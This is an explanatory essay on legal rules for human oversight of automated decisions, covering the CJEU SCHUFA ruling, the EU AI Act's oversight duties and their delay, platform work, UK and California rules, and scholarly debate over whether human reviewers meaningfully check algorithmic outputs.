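SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered whether such a score can itself be a decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

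Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has serious enough effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. As for the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court therefore held that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

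The Court was concerned that if the bank alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score to OQ. The bank might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling makes SCHUFA responsible for that explanation. It also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody complains, and this matters for people who never learn that a decision about them was automated.

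The ruling does not give a number for how strongly is "strongly", a question raised in a commentary on Mondaq. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that rate alone does not show whether its officers read the files. Whether a score counts as a decision also depends on what the bank does, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only advice at another, even if SCHUFA does nothing differently.

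### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, depends much less on who decides. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes scoring applicants for loans or jobs. A skin-examination app can also be high-risk, as a medical device. The list does not include identity checks that only confirm that someone is who she claims to be, or ordinary social media filters. So of the four examples in the 2021 typology, the Act's oversight duties mainly concern the two in which a person makes the final decision. The Digital Services Act separately bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means.

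Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
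- interrupt the system safely.

When software identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign overseers who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider essential. Authority gives an overseer some power over the outcome, and training helps her know when to use it. But Article 26 doesn't mention her intentions, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could give a well-trained manager 400 video interviews to check in four hours. She would have 36 seconds for each, which is too little time even if she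 can override the system.

The division of duties fits automation bias poorly. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload and staffing. The paper argues that deployers should share the duty because Article 26 already requires them to train overseers. It also warns that providers may treat this as a duty to notify people, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since a general warning can make people reject good advice along with bad.

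### Later dates and missing standards

Most of this does not apply yet. The duties for listed uses such as lending and hiring were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, which would include the skin app, they start on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

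The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. They also describe two changes that affect oversight directly. The first weakens a training duty that covered all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, but now have to take measures to support that literacy. Article 26 will still require training for the overseers of high-risk systems. The second change should help oversight by allowing deployers, and not only providers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A bank may therefore be able to compare its refusal rates between ethnic groups, which it could not do without such data.

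Official guidance is still incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address which systems are high-risk but do not settle how well an overseer must perform. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission published the draft on May 19, with more guidelines on compliance to follow. Businesses could comment until July 23.

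A system on the AI Act's high-risk list can avoid the high-risk duties if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* objects that people may still rely too heavily on such a system, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) suggests that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a lender's credit-scoring system should remain high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

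The standards, which will set out how providers can comply, were still unpublished in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that the International Organization for Standardization is also developing guidelines on human oversight for any kind of organisation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* proposes that the EU's standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and the delay leaves time to adopt this proposal. Providers would then have to keep up with that research instead of copying one fixed warning.

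### Three other rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery. Member states must put it into national law by December 2, 2026. Its rules for a decision depend on how much the worker could lose. Software may assign deliveries, but a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask the platform to explain and review important decisions, and it must answer within two weeks. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its systems' decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, with workers' representatives involved. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must act, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

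Unlike most of the other rules described here, the directive thus combines case review with aggregate monitoring. But a platform that only met the minimum could go two years without looking for disparities. In that time, a disparity like the one in the lender's identity check, which took eleven weeks to detect, could do nine times as much harm.

The United Kingdom has instead loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 drops the general prohibition inherited from the GDPR and keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, an organisation may let software make significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in British law on police data, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. When judging whether someone was, an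 organisation must consider how far profiling determined the decision.

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Businesses already using it must comply from January 2027. People can opt out in advance, unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision or qualifies for another exception. Under the rules, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

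| Rule | Who may decide | When a person steps in | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software, in three situations | Usually afterwards, if the applicant asks | Power to reconsider the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Software or a person | While the system is in use | Competence, training, authority and support |
| Platform Work Directive | A person, for account closures and similar harm | Before those decisions, and afterwards if the worker asks | Competence, training, and authority to override |
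| UK Act of 2025 | Software, with limits on sensitive data | Afterwards, if the person asks | Meaningful involvement |
| California's rules | Software, unless the person can and does opt out | Instead of the software, or on appeal | Understanding, analysis and authority |

Under the GDPR, the British law and California's rules, most of the special duties for automated decisions don't apply when a person is in charge of the decision. That gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, much as New York's exemption does for hiring audits. People may be better off with a reviewer who catches mistakes than with a right to appeal, but if the reviewer doesn't catch them, people lose the safeguards for automated decisions and gain very little. Organisations gain less from adding a nominal reviewer under the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive, because many of the duties in those laws apply even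 when software only supports a decision.

### Counting disagreements

Regulators need a way to recognise a nominal reviewer. Green reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, and found that those calling for "meaningful" involvement share the requirements that the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information. These are close to California's conditions. None of the documents gives a standard for deciding whether a particular reviewer meets the three requirements.

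Some guidance therefore treats a decision as automated if reviewers hardly ever disagree with the software. This would penalise an organisation for having accurate software. Suppose a bank's software gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the bank expects its officers to override 100 to prove they are involved. Even officers who recognise every mistake would have to overturn 50 correct decisions to reach the target. Measuring how many deliberately planted errors the officers catch would be fairer to the bank and more useful to its applicants.

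### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Green thinks better definitions alone would not solve the problem. Of the 41 documents he reviewed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize that people keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement. He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. If the law instead gives a right to human review afterwards, the people harmed must find out about that right and use it. Discretion does not help if officials override the wrong cases. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Even meaningful human involvement may fall short, because explanations can make people trust wrong advice more,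 and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also considers the task perverse. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials, and then ask the same officials to check the predictions.

Green's second objection is that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some. If the court did not trust COMPAS without a judge, it needed evidence that a judge made it safe.

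The last point is stronger than the one before it. A court can find that a score made no difference to one defendant's sentence while accepting that it may affect others, so the ruling is not quite as contradictory as Green suggests. But the court did rely on judges to correct errors without evidence that they could. Correcting every error would still not address objections to the system's purpose, such as more surveillance.

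### Justify the system first

Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight", in two stages. First, a government agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be forbidden. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what people stand to lose.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
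|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, mostly or entirely | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, mostly or entirely |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, the agency could let the algorithm assist only if rigorous research showed a benefit. Wherever people and the algorithm worked together, the agency would need evidence that the people could perform their role. Researchers could test the arrangement first with laypeople, then with the officials who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring it afterwards, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups.

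In the second stage, the public or an accountable public body would have to approve the plan. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The 2021 typology takes as given whether a machine or a person decides, and assigns a form of oversight. With this grid, Green first asks who should decide. If Michigan had needed public approval for MiDAS, it would have had to test the system on a sample of claims, and a few dozen might have been enough to justify rejecting it.

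However, if an algorithm is better than the officials it would assist, every month of testing and hearings leaves people with worse decisions. Green puts the burden of proof on the new system, while the existing human procedure may never have passed such a test. His proposal is also meant for governments, and a bank has no equivalent of a city council to approve its credit scores. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm makes a particular prediction, so the evidence he cites doesn't count against aggregate monitoring, which his own plan includes.

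### Two replies

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. Democracies don't trust officials to be wise and honest either, so they use rules to limit the damage officials can do. Laux would do the same for overseers, using six principles. Overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, have limited powers, work transparently, and answer for what they do, including in court.

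At a bank, this might mean that loan officers rotate through the review team, give reasons for approving a refusal as well as for overriding one, and send a sample of their decisions to an outside panel. These measures address bad intentions, which Article 26 largely does not cover, but they would not by themselves make anyone better at spotting a bad refusal. Three reviewers who see the same misleading score may all accept it, so deciding as a group helps most if they first judge the file separately. Laux and Green both rely on institutions, but Laux focuses more on making the overseer's work reliable, while Green would often not appoint an overseer.

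Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi give three reasons why oversight can serve fairness. People may correct a system's bias, they can be held accountable, unlike machines, and they can respond to someone's circumstances with empathy. In one example, a teacher notices that a student keeps doing badly, talks to him, and learns that he has a learning disability or has to care for his siblings. She can then extend his deadlines, whereas a rigid rule would only have lowered his marks.

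Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may rely too much on the machine or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it. They still think the additional safeguard seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. Their first reason does not really answer Green, because it describes the purpose of oversight, and he doubts that oversight works. Their third reason answers him better. The teacher helps because she has found out something that was not in the software's data, which also seems to be why the child-welfare screeners could catch wrong scores. But she needs time to talk to the student, and a reviewer who sees only his marks does not have this extra information.

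They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims. It divides duties awkwardly between providers and deployers, lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole, and does not specify how long oversight should last. It also relies on transparency and explanations, which can encourage people to trust a system too much. Fairness appears only five times in the Act's 144 pages, and the binding articles never define it.

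### Who takes the blame

Making a person accountable for an automated system can mean blaming someone who has little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to the system with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. That person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

Green gives a possible example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies that had supplied the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had not chosen to buy such a system or to use it in a city with many Black residents, whose faces the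 technology was known to recognise poorly.

The detective still had some power. He could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, and Green agrees that the investigators could have been more thorough. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, he was responsible to the extent that he had power, knowledge and self-control. The chief and the suppliers also bear a lot of responsibility, because they knew more about the system's errors and could have prevented all of them by not using it.

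European law mostly places formal responsibility on organisations. Fines under the AI Act fall on providers and deployers, and under the GDPR the organisation that controls the data must be able to show that it complies. This doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the clerk who signed the decision letter. The Platform Work Directive gives overseers some protection by barring platforms from dismissing or punishing them for doing their job. That clearly helps someone who overrides the software more often than her manager would like, but it is less clear whether it would help someone whom the platform blames for failing to override it.

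### Proving automation bias

Suppose a loan applicant sues because an officer followed the software's wrong recommendation without properly checking it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains why this would be hard to prove. A single decision rarely shows automation bias, since the officer might have made the same mistake without the software. An experiment could compare her decisions with and without it, but would probably cost far more than the loan is worth.

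A refused applicant might lose their case even with evidence from a perfect experiment. Suppose officers deciding alone would refuse 40 of 100 creditworthy applicants, wrong advice to refuse raises this to 60, and such advice never makes an officer accept someone they would otherwise have refused. The advice then caused 20 of the 60 refusals. The chance that it changed the outcome for any one of the 60 is only one in three, so none of them could show that it probably did. The advice would have to more than double the number of refusals before any individual could win on this evidence alone.

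According to the paper, expert testimony is the most practical route. A psychologist could examine what the bank told its officers about automation bias, how it designed the screen, and whether timestamps show that they decided too fast to have read the files. Even then, the court has to know what an unbiased decision would have been. It can find this out for a false identity match, but if the fairness criterion is disputed, the provider, the bank and the judge may each have a different answer.

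Complying with the AI Act would not necessarily protect the bank either. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that after *SCHUFA*, a decision may still count as automated under Article 22 even if a trained officer had full authority to change it, because the test is how far the score determined the result. The applicant can therefore point to the bank's pattern of refusals and does not have to prove what the officer was thinking. She would have even better evidence if legislators also required the bank to test its officers with planted errors and disclose the results.
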